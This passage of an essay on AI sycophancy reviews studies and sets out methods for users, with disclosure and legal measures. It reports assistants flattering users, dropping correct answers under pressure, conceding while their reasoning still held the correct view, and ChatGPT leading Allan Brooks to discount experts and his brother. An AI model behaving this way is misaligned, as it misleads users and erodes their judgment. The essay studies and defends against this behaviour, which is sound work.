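Rathje and colleagues warn of "echo chambers", and their finding that people regard disagreeable chatbots as biased seems to fit Nguyen's description of one. But those chatbots still lowered people's certainty, whereas members of a true echo chamber would have been more likely to dismiss them. The chatbots in Hruschka and Appel's experiments also moderated people's views by arguing against them. So after a short conversation, hearing the other side still seems to make people less certain or more moderate.

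Long conversations can cause a more serious problem. ChatGPT gave Allan Brooks reasons to discount the experts and the brother who might have corrected him, which is how an echo chamber works. A sign of this problem in a friend who relies on an assistant is that they now attribute every objection to a fault in the person who raised it.

People can also stay in a bubble because they like it. When Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabeled assistants, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to. Those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice, so some people do value being challenged.

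Whether users notice sycophancy seems to depend on whether they are looking for it. In Bo's experiment, only 7 of 24 students described a difference between the chatbots that was related to agreement. Another five noticed differences in tone, formatting or depth, and the remaining 12 noticed none. Several students blamed their own questions for the sycophantic chatbot's poor help. But in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people asked to rate chatbots for sycophancy scored the highly sycophantic ones 2.32 standard deviations above the others, a very large difference. Those chatbots may have been more blatant, but the raters also had only the rating to do, while Bo's students were working on a difficult problem, as people discussing an idea usually are.

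### From short chats to intellectual discussion

None of these experiments followed someone developing an idea with an assistant for months. The results on personal conflicts are probably the least transferable. In a quarrel, the assistant has only one side's account, and the user is defending their own conduct. In a discussion of the Reformation, the evidence is public, so the assistant can supply what the user has overlooked and the user can check it. We can therefore infer little about intellectual discussion from the size of Cheng's effects. But the sycophantic replies in those experiments were less likely to mention the other person's perspective, and a reply about a historical thesis can omit opposing evidence in the same way.

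Bo's students were more like beginners in history or philosophy. They had an open-ended problem and some hypotheses, but they knew too little to judge the chatbot's answers. Many followed the chatbot in the wrong direction even though they could run the program after each change and see how well it performed. A beginner with a mistaken thesis about the Reformation has no such test, so they may take longer to discover the mistake.

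Conlon and Schwardmann's reassuring result has the opposite limitation. Their participants had only just formed a leaning, usually on an unfamiliar problem, so a few considerations they had overlooked could easily change their minds. A historian who has defended a thesis for years already has answers to the obvious objections. An assistant that raises two of these objections among many compliments tells the historian little new, and would probably moderate their view less than it did the participants'.

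Short experiments also can't test the spirals in the Bayesian models, which develop over dozens of rounds on one subject. The policy discussions in Naveed and Fain's experiment averaged 3.4 exchanges. Ibrahim's participants used their assistant for three weeks, but it kept no memory between conversations and they could choose among 16 topics, so no single belief had much chance to strengthen. Their humility didn't change, which is evidence against a general loss of openness but weaker evidence about what happens to one cherished idea.

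The evidence suggests that people benefit modestly from asking an ordinary assistant about a subject on which they have no firm view. The case for harm is stronger for beginners who start with a mistaken idea, and for people whose assistant supports them much more strongly than an ordinary one would. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 54 other models and found that their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average, while their more sycophantic version was far more sycophantic than the models on the market. But their test used short opening messages on neutral subjects. An assistant that has a user's profile, or has already praised the same thesis many times, may behave more like the sycophantic version.

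### Checking one person

To check whether their own reasoning has declined, a user needs a record of what they believed before the assistant replied, because an average effect doesn't show what happened to any one person. They can write down specific claims their thesis depends on, such as how many editions of a pamphlet appeared, give each a probability before and after the discussion, and then check which are true. If they were 90% confident in each of 20 unrelated claims, about 18 should be true. A well-calibrated person would get 14 or fewer right only about once in a hundred such tests.

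Many people are overconfident without an assistant, so the user should compare these claims with others they worked out alone or with colleagues. Similar results would suggest that the assistant is not the cause of the overconfidence. If the confidence ratings rise after the discussion but the share of true claims doesn't, the assistant has probably made the user's calibration worse.

If the user's thesis has no answer to look up, a friend or teacher can ask the user to state the best case against it, then show the statement to someone who holds the opposing view. If that person doesn't recognize their own position in it, the user has probably heard only a weak version of the objections. It also helps to ask what the user last changed because of an objection, and who raised it. A user who has changed nothing in months may have been right, but should be able to name a serious objection and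 explain why it failed.

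## Setting up a discussion so that the assistant's judgment is informative

An assistant's verdict on a thesis is informative only if a worse thesis would have received a worse verdict. Knowing about sycophancy doesn't make the verdict informative, and in simulations by Chandra and colleagues, even informed users sometimes became certain of falsehoods. Withholding one's opinion until the assistant has answered helps more. This only works from the start, because users can't take an opinion back once the assistant has read it.

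### Writing the view down first

Suppose a user plans an essay arguing that the Reformation would have remained a local dispute in Saxony without the printing press. Before opening the assistant, they write down the thesis, their confidence in it (say 70%), their main reasons, and what would change their mind. With this record, they can tell later whether a new argument or just the assistant's approval changed their confidence. They should keep the note where the assistant can't read it.

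This step fails if the thesis is vague, since no evidence could count against a thesis like "the press mattered". Writing a view down may also make people more reluctant to give it up, so the note should include what would change their mind.

### Asking before revealing the view

The user then asks how far the Reformation would have spread without the press, and doesn't say what they think. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested the effect of such wording. They wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into ten statements for or against the same claim. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to them all, and two models graded the replies for sycophancy, which included flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults. Replies to questions scored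 near zero, while replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher on the grading scale. Scores rose further when the statements included "I believe", and again when they included "I am convinced".

Part of this gap comes from the measure, because a reply can't agree excessively with an opinion that nobody has stated. This is also the reason to ask a question instead of stating an opinion. But the topics had no clear right answers, so the experiment doesn't show that neutral questions produce more accurate replies.

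Someone who has already typed out an opinion can ask the assistant to rewrite it as a question and then answer the question. This reduced sycophancy more than telling the model to respond "without being sycophantic". It worked even better when a separate model rewrote the opinion, so that the model answering the question never saw the original statement. A user can imitate this by asking for the rewrite in one chat and pasting the question into another.

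A question can still reveal the user's opinion, as "Isn't it obvious that the press was decisive?" does. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) found in *SWAY* that commands of the form "Consider that it is certainly the case" swayed six models more consistently than other wordings did.

The assistant may also know the user's opinion from earlier chats. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) used two weeks of conversations from 38 people and found that stored user profiles were associated with the largest increases in agreement, 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users can avoid this by asking in a temporary chat with memory and custom instructions turned off, as Mikah Sargent did when testing GPT-6 for TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026).

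An assistant often answers a neutral question about a contested subject with a neutral survey of opinions. The user can then ask it for the probability that a particular thesis is true and the strongest reason on each side.

Hiding a correct view can make the assistant's answers less accurate. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, put about 42,000 factual questions to 14 models, with and without a suggested answer. On average across topics, a wrong suggestion made models abandon a correct answer 19.5% of the time, while a correct suggestion made them abandon a wrong one 52.8% of the time. Knowledgeable users might therefore get more correct answers by stating their view, but the extra correct answers would be ones they already had.

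### Presenting the view as someone else's

The neutral answer doesn't tell the user whether their own argument works. To find out, they can show it to the assistant as the work of a student whose essay they are reading. Rajtmajer (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, showed seven models the same Reddit posts either as another person's account or as the user's own. The models softened or withheld criticism when the post was the user's own, often by becoming noncommittal, and most of all when the user seemed lonely or distressed. A user who wants a frank opinion should therefore not mention having spent a difficult year on the essay. *BASIL* (2025) similarly reports that models' estimates moved much further toward a belief when it was the user's than when it was a third party's.

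Dubois and colleagues found that replacing "I believe" with "the user believes" reduced sycophancy only slightly, and by less than telling the model not to be sycophantic. This is probably because "the user" is still the person the assistant is answering.

Whom the user credits with an answer also affects the model's accuracy. In tests by Seo and colleagues, models answered about 57% of questions correctly when the message contained no opinion. Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points when the message credited a wrong answer to an expert, and by less when it credited the answer to ChatGPT. Models were swayed least by an answer the user was "not very sure" about and most by "We think the answer is," which lowered accuracy by 29 points. Seo and colleagues caution that this last wording, which went on to ask what "we" think, may have led models to continue a script. Still, people easily slip into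 "we" after working with an assistant for an hour.

Claims about the user's expertise or the importance of the task made little difference. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) suggests that claims of expertise have little effect because the internal representations of the models it examined barely differed between levels of expertise. A user therefore gains little by adding that they are a beginner or that the essay is very important.

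Hiding that the user wrote a draft doesn't work if the draft is obviously theirs, or if they reveal an attitude toward it. Assistants tested by Sharma and colleagues were harsher on work the user disliked, so attributing an essay to "a rival of mine" invites criticism just as presenting it as the user's own invites praise.

### Asking for cases that would refute it

A well-made argument can still rest on selected examples, so the user should ask what evidence we would expect to find if the thesis were false, and whether anyone has found it. If the thesis is that the printing press drove the Reformation, that evidence might include towns that turned Protestant early without a printer, or printing centers that remained Catholic, as Cologne did. Asking for counterexamples works better than asking whether the thesis is sound, because the user can look up each case.

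But an assistant that knows the user's thesis may still choose weak cases. In the 2-4-6 experiment, people found the rule most often when the assistant took its examples from a fixed list and ignored their guess. The user can do something similar in a new chat by asking for the 20 largest cities of the Holy Roman Empire in 1520, with the date each first had a printer and the date, if any, it turned Protestant. The assistant has little room to pick cases when it must give a complete list, though it may still get dates wrong.

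Users can also defeat this step themselves by explaining away every case. Before seeing the list, they should decide how many exceptions would lower their confidence, and by how much.

### Arguing the other side in a fresh session

The user next opens a new chat and claims to hold the opposite view, that the Reformation would have spread widely without the press. If the assistant approves of that too, its approval of the original thesis meant little.

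The chat should be new because models give in more often as a conversation goes on. *Measuring LLM Sycophancy under Sustained Multi-Turn Pressure* (Huang, 2026) tested seven models, including four commercial systems, by having a simulated user argue for a mistaken view for up to 25 turns. All seven gave in more often in longer conversations, and emotional appeals were the tactic most closely associated with giving in. Where the models' reasoning was visible, it often still contained the correct position when the reply conceded, so any displayed reasoning is worth reading when an assistant suddenly changes its position.

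TWiT.tv reports a similar result from a study by researchers at the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M, presented at the language-AI conference EMNLP. Chatbots that had first rejected an obvious falsehood, such as a flat Earth, accepted it after being pushed several more times. The University of Cincinnati says AI companies have made substantial changes since the study, so its results may overstate how easily current models give in.

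### A test with ten pairs of sessions

A single pair of sessions may mislead because an assistant can answer the same message differently each time. Suppose the user runs ten pairs with memory off. In one session of each pair, they say they believe the Reformation would have remained local without the printing press, and in the other, they say they believe it would have spread anyway. They include the same facts in both messages and vary the wording from pair to pair.

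The assistant sides with both users in seven pairs. In the other three, it tells both that the Reformation would have spread anyway.

In each pair, one of the users holds the view that the assistant would reach on the merits, and it would agree with that user in any case. It sides with both only when it also agrees with the other one regardless of the merits. The share of two-sided pairs therefore estimates the sycophancy rate, π, at 7/10 = 0.7. With the accuracy rates assumed earlier, where an assistant judging on the merits endorses 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, the likelihood ratio of an agreement is

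(0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9) / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.97 / 0.73 ≈ 1.3

If the user had asked only once, by stating the thesis, and the assistant had approved, the user's confidence should have risen from 70% to about 76%. Approval from an impartial assistant would have justified raising it to about 95%.

The three remaining pairs are more informative than the seven, because in them the assistant rejected the thesis even when the user had said they believed it. Such an objection has a likelihood ratio of 1 to 9 however sycophantic the assistant is. Like repeated agreements, the three objections count roughly as one, so together they would lower the user's confidence from 70% to about 21%.

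Ten pairs give only a rough estimate of π. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.93, so the likelihood ratio of an agreement could be anywhere from 2.3 to 1.06, and one approving reply could justify raising the user's confidence to anywhere from 84% to 71%. With 70 two-sided pairs out of 100, the interval for π would narrow to between 0.60 and 0.79. Even 84% is far below the 95% that a naive user would adopt.

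The calculation also makes several assumptions:

- The two stated views must be strict opposites. If both could be partly right, an honest assistant might agree with both users.
- Nobody has measured the 90% and 10% rates for contested history, and an assistant's judgment there is probably worse. With 70% and 30%, the ratio of an agreement falls to 1.15, and that of an objection weakens to 3 to 7.
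- The assistant must be equally ready to agree in either direction, although it may defer more readily to a user who holds the popular view.
- Someone has to decide what counts as siding with a user. It's best to set a rule for noncommittal replies beforehand, and to have a friend sort the replies without knowing what the user really thinks.

The result applies to this thesis and perhaps to similar ones. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) reports that, in a study of medical questions, sycophancy varied more between questions than between models. On single messages, the odds of a sycophantic reply were 67 times higher for a question one standard deviation more prone to sycophancy than average, and 3.2 times higher for a model one standard deviation more prone to it. A model's published sycophancy rate is therefore a poor substitute for testing the model on one's own subject.

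Bhalla and Gligorić use the same idea on a larger scale. They present hundreds of items with opposite opinions attached, then divide how often a model endorses a claim when the user affirms it by how often it does so when the user denies it. The score is the base-10 logarithm of that ratio, so 0 means that the user's opinion makes no difference, and 1 means that the model endorses the claim ten times as often when the user affirms it. The method suits contested subjects because it needs no correct answers. For ten pairs, a simple count is safer because the ratio's denominator can be zero. This would have happened in the example, where the assistant never endorsed the thesis to a user who denied it.

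### Telling the assistant to disagree

Many users would rather add one instruction, such as "don't just agree with me", than run 20 sessions. Lee cites a Tech Xplore report of October 22, 2026, on a Georgia Tech simulation in which such an instruction reduced replies endorsing delusions by 73.8%. This is a relative reduction, so if an assistant had endorsed 40 delusional messages in 100, it would still endorse about 10. The figure also covers only delusions, which an assistant should always reject. An assistant that rejected everything would have achieved a 100% reduction, so we can't infer from the figure whether the instruction makes approval of a plausible thesis more informative.

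Other tests found such instructions less dependable. Bhalla and Gligorić told models "Do not be sycophantic" and not to let the user's premise influence their answer. This made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic and made Claude Haiku 4.5 disagree with users more. Where the instruction did help, it helped least when users sounded certain. Dubois and colleagues found that a similar instruction reduced sycophancy, but by less than turning statements into questions.

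Bhalla and Gligorić had more success by making models reason about the opposite case. Before answering, the model had to state what the user's message suggested, what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, and what it would answer if it ignored the user's assumption. On debate questions where users sounded certain, Claude Opus 4.6 had endorsed claims about 25 times as often when the user affirmed them as when the user denied them. With the added reasoning, it endorsed them about 5% more often (its score fell from 1.40 to 0.02). In a further test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to real evidence while reasoning this way.

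A user can type the same questions into a chat, but the researchers also gave the models ten worked examples and required yes-or-no answers, so the effect on a long discussion may be weaker. Some models overcorrected. Claude Haiku's score reached −0.37 when users sounded certain, which means it endorsed a claim less than half as often when the user affirmed it as when the user denied it. Such a model could reject a good thesis because the user expressed confidence in it.

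### Checking without the assistant

These steps reveal whether an answer depends on the user's opinion, but an assistant can also give the same wrong answer to everyone. Seo and colleagues found that larger models resisted wrong suggestions better than small ones but were no better at correcting their own errors. The user should therefore identify the claims the thesis depends on and check them without relying on the assistant's word.

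For a historical claim, that means opening the source and looking for relevant sources the assistant didn't mention. Pasting the source into the chat also helps. *Why LLMs Give In* reports that grounding, which generally means having a model answer from supplied material, reduced sycophancy without eliminating it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that when a message contained both the user's belief and a contrary claim credited to a reliable source, models more often sided with the source. But a model may accept a claim because it is credited to a reliable source, even if that source never made it, so the user still has to read the original.

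If the claim is a number, the user can do the calculation or run the code themselves, which is safer than asking the assistant whether the result looks right. They can run a mathematical argument through a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. The checker doesn't test whether the formal statement means what the user intended, so a person has to compare the two. Allan Brooks could have used software that ChatGPT hadn't written to test his supposed method for breaking encryption on a key whose solution he didn't know.

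An interpretation, such as the essay's main thesis, needs a human critic. The user should choose someone who knows the subject and has no reason to please them, and shouldn't mention that an assistant liked the argument. This step fails if the user keeps asking until they find a critic who approves.

### The costs of asking this way

Objections the assistant produces on request are weak evidence in themselves, so the user has to judge their content. It helps to also ask for the strongest objection to the opposite thesis and compare the two. Beginners are most likely to drop a good idea, because they often can't tell a serious objection from one that only sounds impressive. They should be less confident in the thesis until they have checked the objection outside the chat, and abandon it only if the objection holds up.

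Measures against sycophancy can also make an assistant worse at accepting good corrections. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* reports that removing a tiny set of internal weights that supported sycophancy in open models made the models less sycophantic, but also less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. A user who has made an assistant very stubborn should test whether it will still change its answer when given a good reason.

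A neutral question takes no longer to ask than a leading one, so users can always start with a neutral one. Twenty sessions and a human critic are worth the time for a thesis that someone will publish, teach or act on, but hardly for a casual question about the Reformation. Users should repeat the paired test when the maker releases a new model.

People who want approval won't do any of this. Lee reports on an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. Participants found an ordinary chatbot about as enjoyable as one designed to validate them, and it prompted about as little thought. Someone who wants approval therefore has no obvious reason to change how they ask. But Conlon and Schwardmann found that their participants did not prefer the more sycophantic assistant, and that frequent AI users moved further from their initial leanings after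 the assistant's advice.

If someone won't test their own view, a friend can put the question neutrally in another chat and show them the answer. Developers can also help. The UK AI Security Institute's web page *Ask Don't Tell* suggests that they instruct their models to rephrase a user's statement as a question before answering it, which would also reach users who don't think to ask one themselves.

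## What would have to be disclosed for trust to be warranted

Users could avoid much of the work of testing an assistant with 20 sessions on a single thesis if makers disclosed what those sessions are meant to reveal. Trust is warranted when a source meets the conditions for being believed and the person has good reason to think it does. Disclosure can provide that reason, but it can't make a flattering assistant reliable. It might still help users decide which of the assistant's answers to believe.

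A general warning doesn't let a user discount the assistant's verdicts correctly, because approvals and objections need different discounts. If an assistant agrees automatically 60% of the time (π = 0.6) and otherwise judges 90% of claims correctly, a user who starts at 50% confidence should move to 60% after an approval and to 10% after an objection. If a warning makes the user wary, so that they give every verdict a likelihood ratio of only 2, they will move to 67% after an approval and 33% after an objection. They still give approvals too much weight, and they now give objections far too little.

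| What the maker discloses | Condition of trust it bears on | What the user can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker is an AI | Whether the source can be sincere | Drop assumptions that hold only for people |
| It may flatter | Sincerity | Be warier, without knowing by how much |
| This model's measured sycophancy rate | Conditional reliability | Discount approvals by a definite amount on similar questions |
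| What its maker trained it to maximize | Having no stake in the answer | Expect errors that please |
| What evidence it left out | Candor | Weigh the missing reasons directly |
| What it would have told a user with the opposite view | Independence and safety | See whether this particular approval means anything |

### Warning labels

Whether the speaker is an AI matters to philosophers who think only persons can testify. But ChatGPT users already know they are talking to an AI, and in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, approval influenced people equally whether they thought a person or an AI had written it.

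Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested the first two disclosures. They recruited people who had been in a real dispute, for example over excluding someone, and had them discuss it with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o with instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". One group saw no label. The other three saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation:

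- The basic label stated that the chatbot was AI, not human.
- The sycophancy label added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- The impact label also stated that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

Afterwards, the 2,610 participants rated the chatbot, how right they had been, and whether they should apologize or otherwise make amends. The table shows each label's effect compared with no label, in standard deviations. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

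| Outcome | Basic label | Sycophancy label | Impact label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | Below 0.08 in size | −0.18* | −0.16* |
| Trust in its performance | Below 0.08 in size | −0.11* | −0.11* |
| Perceived objectivity | Below 0.08 in size | −0.11* | −0.11* |
| Likelihood of using it again | Below 0.08 in size | −0.15* | −0.11* |
| Feeling in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
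| Willingness to make amends | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The two explicit labels made people trust the chatbot less and consider it less objective, but did not reliably change how they saw their own conduct. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels may give "a false sense of protection".

Their evidence that labels fail to reduce influence is weaker than their title suggests. They decided beforehand that 0.15 standard deviations was the smallest benefit that mattered, and that they would call a label ineffective only if the data ruled out a benefit that large. The data rule it out for the effect of the basic and impact labels on willingness to make amends. But for feeling in the right, the 95% confidence intervals for the two explicit labels extend to −0.19 and −0.20, so a modest benefit remains possible. The estimates of −0.08 and −0.09 are also close to the significant effect of −0.11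 on perceived objectivity.

Even the largest of these possible benefits, 0.20 standard deviations, would be small. If the standard deviation of people's ratings is about 1.5 points on the seven-point scale, that is 0.3 points. In the earlier experiment on real conflicts, people who received approval rated themselves one point more in the right than people who received disapproval. The label experiment had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so we can't tell how much influence there was for the label to remove.

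The labels also didn't say how often the chatbot would side with users regardless of what had happened, which users needed to know to discount its replies correctly. This chatbot always took the user's side, so its approval was no evidence that the user was right (a likelihood ratio of 1). A participant who fully believed the label, but took "may" to mean three times in ten, would still have had reason to raise their confidence that they were right from 50% to 72%. Because the chatbot was meant never to side against anyone, the experiment also couldn't show whether warned users give objections the weight they deserve.

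Ibrahim and colleagues suggest other reasons why the labels were weak. People felt just as understood and cared for with the labels as without them, and these feelings may be what influences them. People may also believe that flattery works on others but not on themselves. And a warning may make people think they understand the system, which can lead them to rely on it more. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite Chan and Sengupta's 2010 finding that flattery affects people's behavior even when they recognize it as insincere.

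Fact-checkers' labels, by contrast, do reduce belief in false posts. Each label addresses one claim, whereas a sycophancy banner covers every reply and leaves the user to work out which ones to doubt. A more specific warning might therefore work better.

A result about quarrels may not fully apply to intellectual discussion, but the evidence from politics is similar. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, Marvel and Ju report in *Inoculating Citizens against Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI causes in political discussions. In experiments that Hedrih describes, one-sided facts influenced political views more than validation did. This may explain why the labels did not help, since a warning about validation gives people no reason to look for missing facts.

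*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, August 2026) argues that disclaimers can increase trust because readers take an admission of fallibility as a sign of honesty. In the study, 52 people rated short paragraphs about finance, medicine and AI. Each paragraph had no disclaimer, one in small print at the end, one in bold at the end, or a banner at the top. Participants rated the disclaimer's influence on them from 1 to 5.

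This "transparency paradox" is a reasonable hypothesis, but the study offers only weak evidence for it. That evidence comes from open comments, such as one participant's remark that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. The disclaimer's position had no significant effect. People who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12, compared with 3.40 for the bold one, so their ratings can't reflect a disclaimer they had read. Todkar also infers "banner blindness" from a rating of 3.11 for banners on paragraphs about AI, only 0.01 below the rating for no disclaimer. The study tests whether AI disclaimers lower trust by comparing paragraphs about AI with paragraphs on other subjects, which can't separate the disclaimer's effect from the subject's.

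### Publishing the sycophancy rate

Users can use a measured rate of sycophancy to decide how much to discount an assistant's approval. The informed users in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues had to work this out from the replies. But the published rate must match the assistant people use. Naveed and Fain tested GPT-5.4-mini on questions where the user had already stated an opinion. With no special instructions, the model's answer matched the user's opinion 71.7% of the time. Instructions to be objective lowered this to 54.8%, and instructions to be strongly sycophantic raised it to 89.5%.

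These percentages are not values of π. If the stated opinions are evenly divided between two possible answers, a model that ignored them would still match half of them. On that assumption, a match rate m gives

m = π + (1 − π)/2, so π = 2m − 1

The sycophancy rates are then about 0.10 for the objective version, 0.43 for the ordinary one and 0.79 for the strongly sycophantic one. With the accuracy rates assumed earlier, an approval should raise a user's confidence from 50% to 83% if it comes from the objective version, 66% if it comes from the ordinary one and 55% if it comes from the strongly sycophantic one.

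Companies build different products on the same model and write their own instructions for each, which users usually can't see. If the model's maker measures its agreeableness without those instructions, the result could badly mislead someone using a tutoring app. The disclosed figure has to describe the finished product, including its instructions and its memory of the user.

The maker must also state which behaviors the figure covers because, as Ye and colleagues point out, different tests of sycophancy measure different things.

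Makers should publish how often an assistant approves true claims as well as false ones, for several kinds of question, because a single number isn't enough even for one behavior. Suppose two assistants each approve 20% of false claims, but one approves 95% of true claims and the other only 40%. Approval from the first is stronger evidence that a claim is true, with a likelihood ratio of 4.75 compared with 2 for the second. Publishing the approval rate for true claims would also make it possible to detect an assistant that had become less sycophantic by objecting to everything.

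### Disclosing what training rewarded

Readers of medical research want to know who paid for a study, and users of an AI assistant might similarly want to know what its developer rewarded in training. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that thumbs-up ratings helped train its withdrawn GPT-4o update. A user who knows this about an assistant can expect errors that please people. Such a disclosure is more useful than a general warning because it suggests which answers to doubt.

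Disclosing what a model was trained for doesn't tell the user how much to doubt its agreement. Companies train their models on human preferences in broadly similar ways, yet rates of inappropriate agreement differed enormously between models in the Meta study. Training can also cause sycophancy when it isn't meant to win approval. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites work by Ibrahim and colleagues showing that models tuned to be warm and empathetic became more sycophantic and less reliable. A company could truthfully report that it had trained for warmth without anyone recognizing the risk of sycophancy.

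Auditors and researchers can make better use of this disclosure. If they know what a maker rewarded, they know which behaviors to test.

### Disclosing what the assistant left out

The user in the Reformation example, who receives only facts that support their thesis, needs to see the missing ones. No assistant could list everything it omitted, because that would include most of what it knows, so it would need a standard of relevance. Conlon and Schwardmann show how to set one. They listed 201 considerations for and against the choices in their experiment. A language model then marked which of these the chatbot had raised in each conversation and added any the list had missed. The unmarked considerations were the omitted evidence.

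An assistant's maker could do something similar by having a second model list the main considerations on a question without seeing the user's opinion. The assistant would then show the user any that its own reply left out. If the assistant made the list itself after reading the user's thesis, it might choose weak objections.

This disclosure makes the assistant's verdict less important because users can weigh the missing reasons themselves, although it doesn't show them how far to discount the verdict. It helps beginners less, because they may not know whether an omitted fact is serious.

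### Showing the answer to the opposite view

A maker could also have the assistant answer each message that states an opinion twice, once as the user wrote it and once with the opinion reversed, and show both replies. This is the paired test from the previous section, run automatically on a single question. Users would learn more from it than from the sycophancy rate, because it tests the reply they are reading.

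Suppose the assistant reaches the same judgment on the merits whether the user holds the thesis or the opposite view. It then sides with both users with probability π, as in the paired test. That probability is the same whether the thesis is true or false, so siding with both has a likelihood ratio of 1. If the assistant approves the thesis and rejects the opposite view, the approval isn't automatic and has the full ratio of 9.

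With π = 0.6, 100 theses of which half are true would produce these results:

| The two replies | Number of theses | True theses among them | Confidence the user should have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side with both users | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| Support the thesis both times | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Reject the thesis both times | 20 | 2 | 10% |

A user who knew only the sycophancy rate would have 60% confidence in each of the 80 approvals. The second reply lets the user distinguish the 20 approvals that warrant 90% confidence from the 60 that warrant no more confidence than the user started with, without needing to know π.

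The two replies also reveal some of the omitted evidence. In the Reformation example, the user who heard about illiteracy would also see the print runs of Luther's pamphlets.

This method roughly doubles the computing needed, and a thesis with several parts may have no clear opposite. It also doesn't reveal errors that the assistant would make whatever the user believed. If developers trained assistants to look consistent, the assistants might just give two equally vague replies.

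An easier option is to flag sycophantic replies as they appear, since *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* points out that users rarely notice them on their own. Imagine a detector that catches four out of five automatic approvals and wrongly flags one in ten of the others. In the example above, 30 of the 80 approvals would go unflagged, and about 22 of those theses would be true. A user could then have 74% confidence in an unflagged approval, instead of 60%. An imperfect flag can help, provided users know how often it is wrong.

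### The dispute over transparency

These disclosures make an assistant more transparent, but philosophers disagree about whether transparency helps people trust well. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, Onora O'Neill argued that institutions had become much more open without becoming more trusted. She considered deception a greater threat to trust than secrecy, and publishing more material doesn't prevent deception. People need evidence that someone is trustworthy in the matter at hand, in a form they can assess. A student can't learn from even a completely open safety report whether to believe an assistant's praise of an essay.

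C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Transparency Is Surveillance* that transparency harms expertise. Experts often have good reasons that only other experts can appreciate. If they must justify themselves to the public, they may invent reasons the public will accept, or do only what they can justify to the public. Nguyen doesn't want to abolish transparency, because it also exposes bias and corruption.

His argument suggests that if makers reward explanations that users find convincing, training will favor reasons that users already accept, which is another form of sycophancy. A compulsory sycophancy score could cause a similar problem by giving makers an incentive to reduce only the behaviors it covers. Neither problem arises when the assistant shows its reply to the opposite view, because nobody has to find that reply convincing.

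Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues (2024), in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, want chatbots to have more reflective transparency and less phenomenological transparency. A system is *reflectively transparent* if people can see what data it learned from and why it produced a given answer. It is *phenomenologically transparent* if users stop noticing it, as an experienced carpenter stops noticing the hammer. Chatbots have little reflective transparency, so users can't easily examine their biases or the limits of their knowledge. Chatbots are also highly phenomenologically transparent, and their smooth, confident replies give users little reason to try.

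A mistake can interrupt this smoothness. In 2023, one of the authors asked ChatGPT when Leonardo painted the *Mona Lisa*, and it answered 1815, almost three centuries after he died. Someone who knew Leonardo's dates would have stopped and begun to doubt its other answers. An agreeable assistant seldom prompts such doubt, because its errors tend to repeat what the user already believes.

Heersmink and colleagues recommend that makers publish more about their data and models, and that chatbots cite sources and state how confident they are. Magnus's point about chatbots limits how much publishing about data and models can help, because knowing how a system works does not tell anyone when to believe it. A user may understand how raters' preferences encouraged agreement and still not know whether the assistant's approval of a particular thesis was automatic. People sensibly rely on thermometers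 without being able to explain how they work, because someone has tested them.

O'Neill's standard is therefore better for users, who need evidence of how an assistant behaves more than they need to see how it works. Reflective transparency matters mainly to the experts who check whether a maker's published figures are true. Still, Heersmink and colleagues are right that some interruption is useful, even if it makes the conversation less fluent, but it should be brief. Marchal and colleagues cite research showing that people may ignore a complex explanation, or trust a system more just because it offers one.

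### What makers and the law now provide

AI developers' disclosures about sycophancy mostly compare models, as with the scores in Anthropic's system cards. These comparisons can show that a model has improved, but not how much users should discount its praise. Scientific American reports that Cheng and colleagues want developers to audit models for sycophancy before release.

Legal disclosure rules have focused on the least informative item, that the speaker is an AI. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for this duty. California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to give a similar notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. Operators must repeat the reminder at least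 every three hours for users they know are minors.

These notices can prevent people from mistaking a chatbot for a person. The label experiment found no evidence that they protect against flattery, since the basic label had no detectable effect on any outcome.

New York has gone beyond notices with a law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026, according to Levy (2026) in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. The text of the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bans conduct, although Ibrahim and colleagues cite the bill in connection with warning labels. From January 1, 2027, operators may not provide minors with a chatbot that engages in "flattery or sycophancy". The state can seek up to $25,000 per violation. The law covers general assistants as well as companion apps, with exceptions for customer service and some narrow tools.

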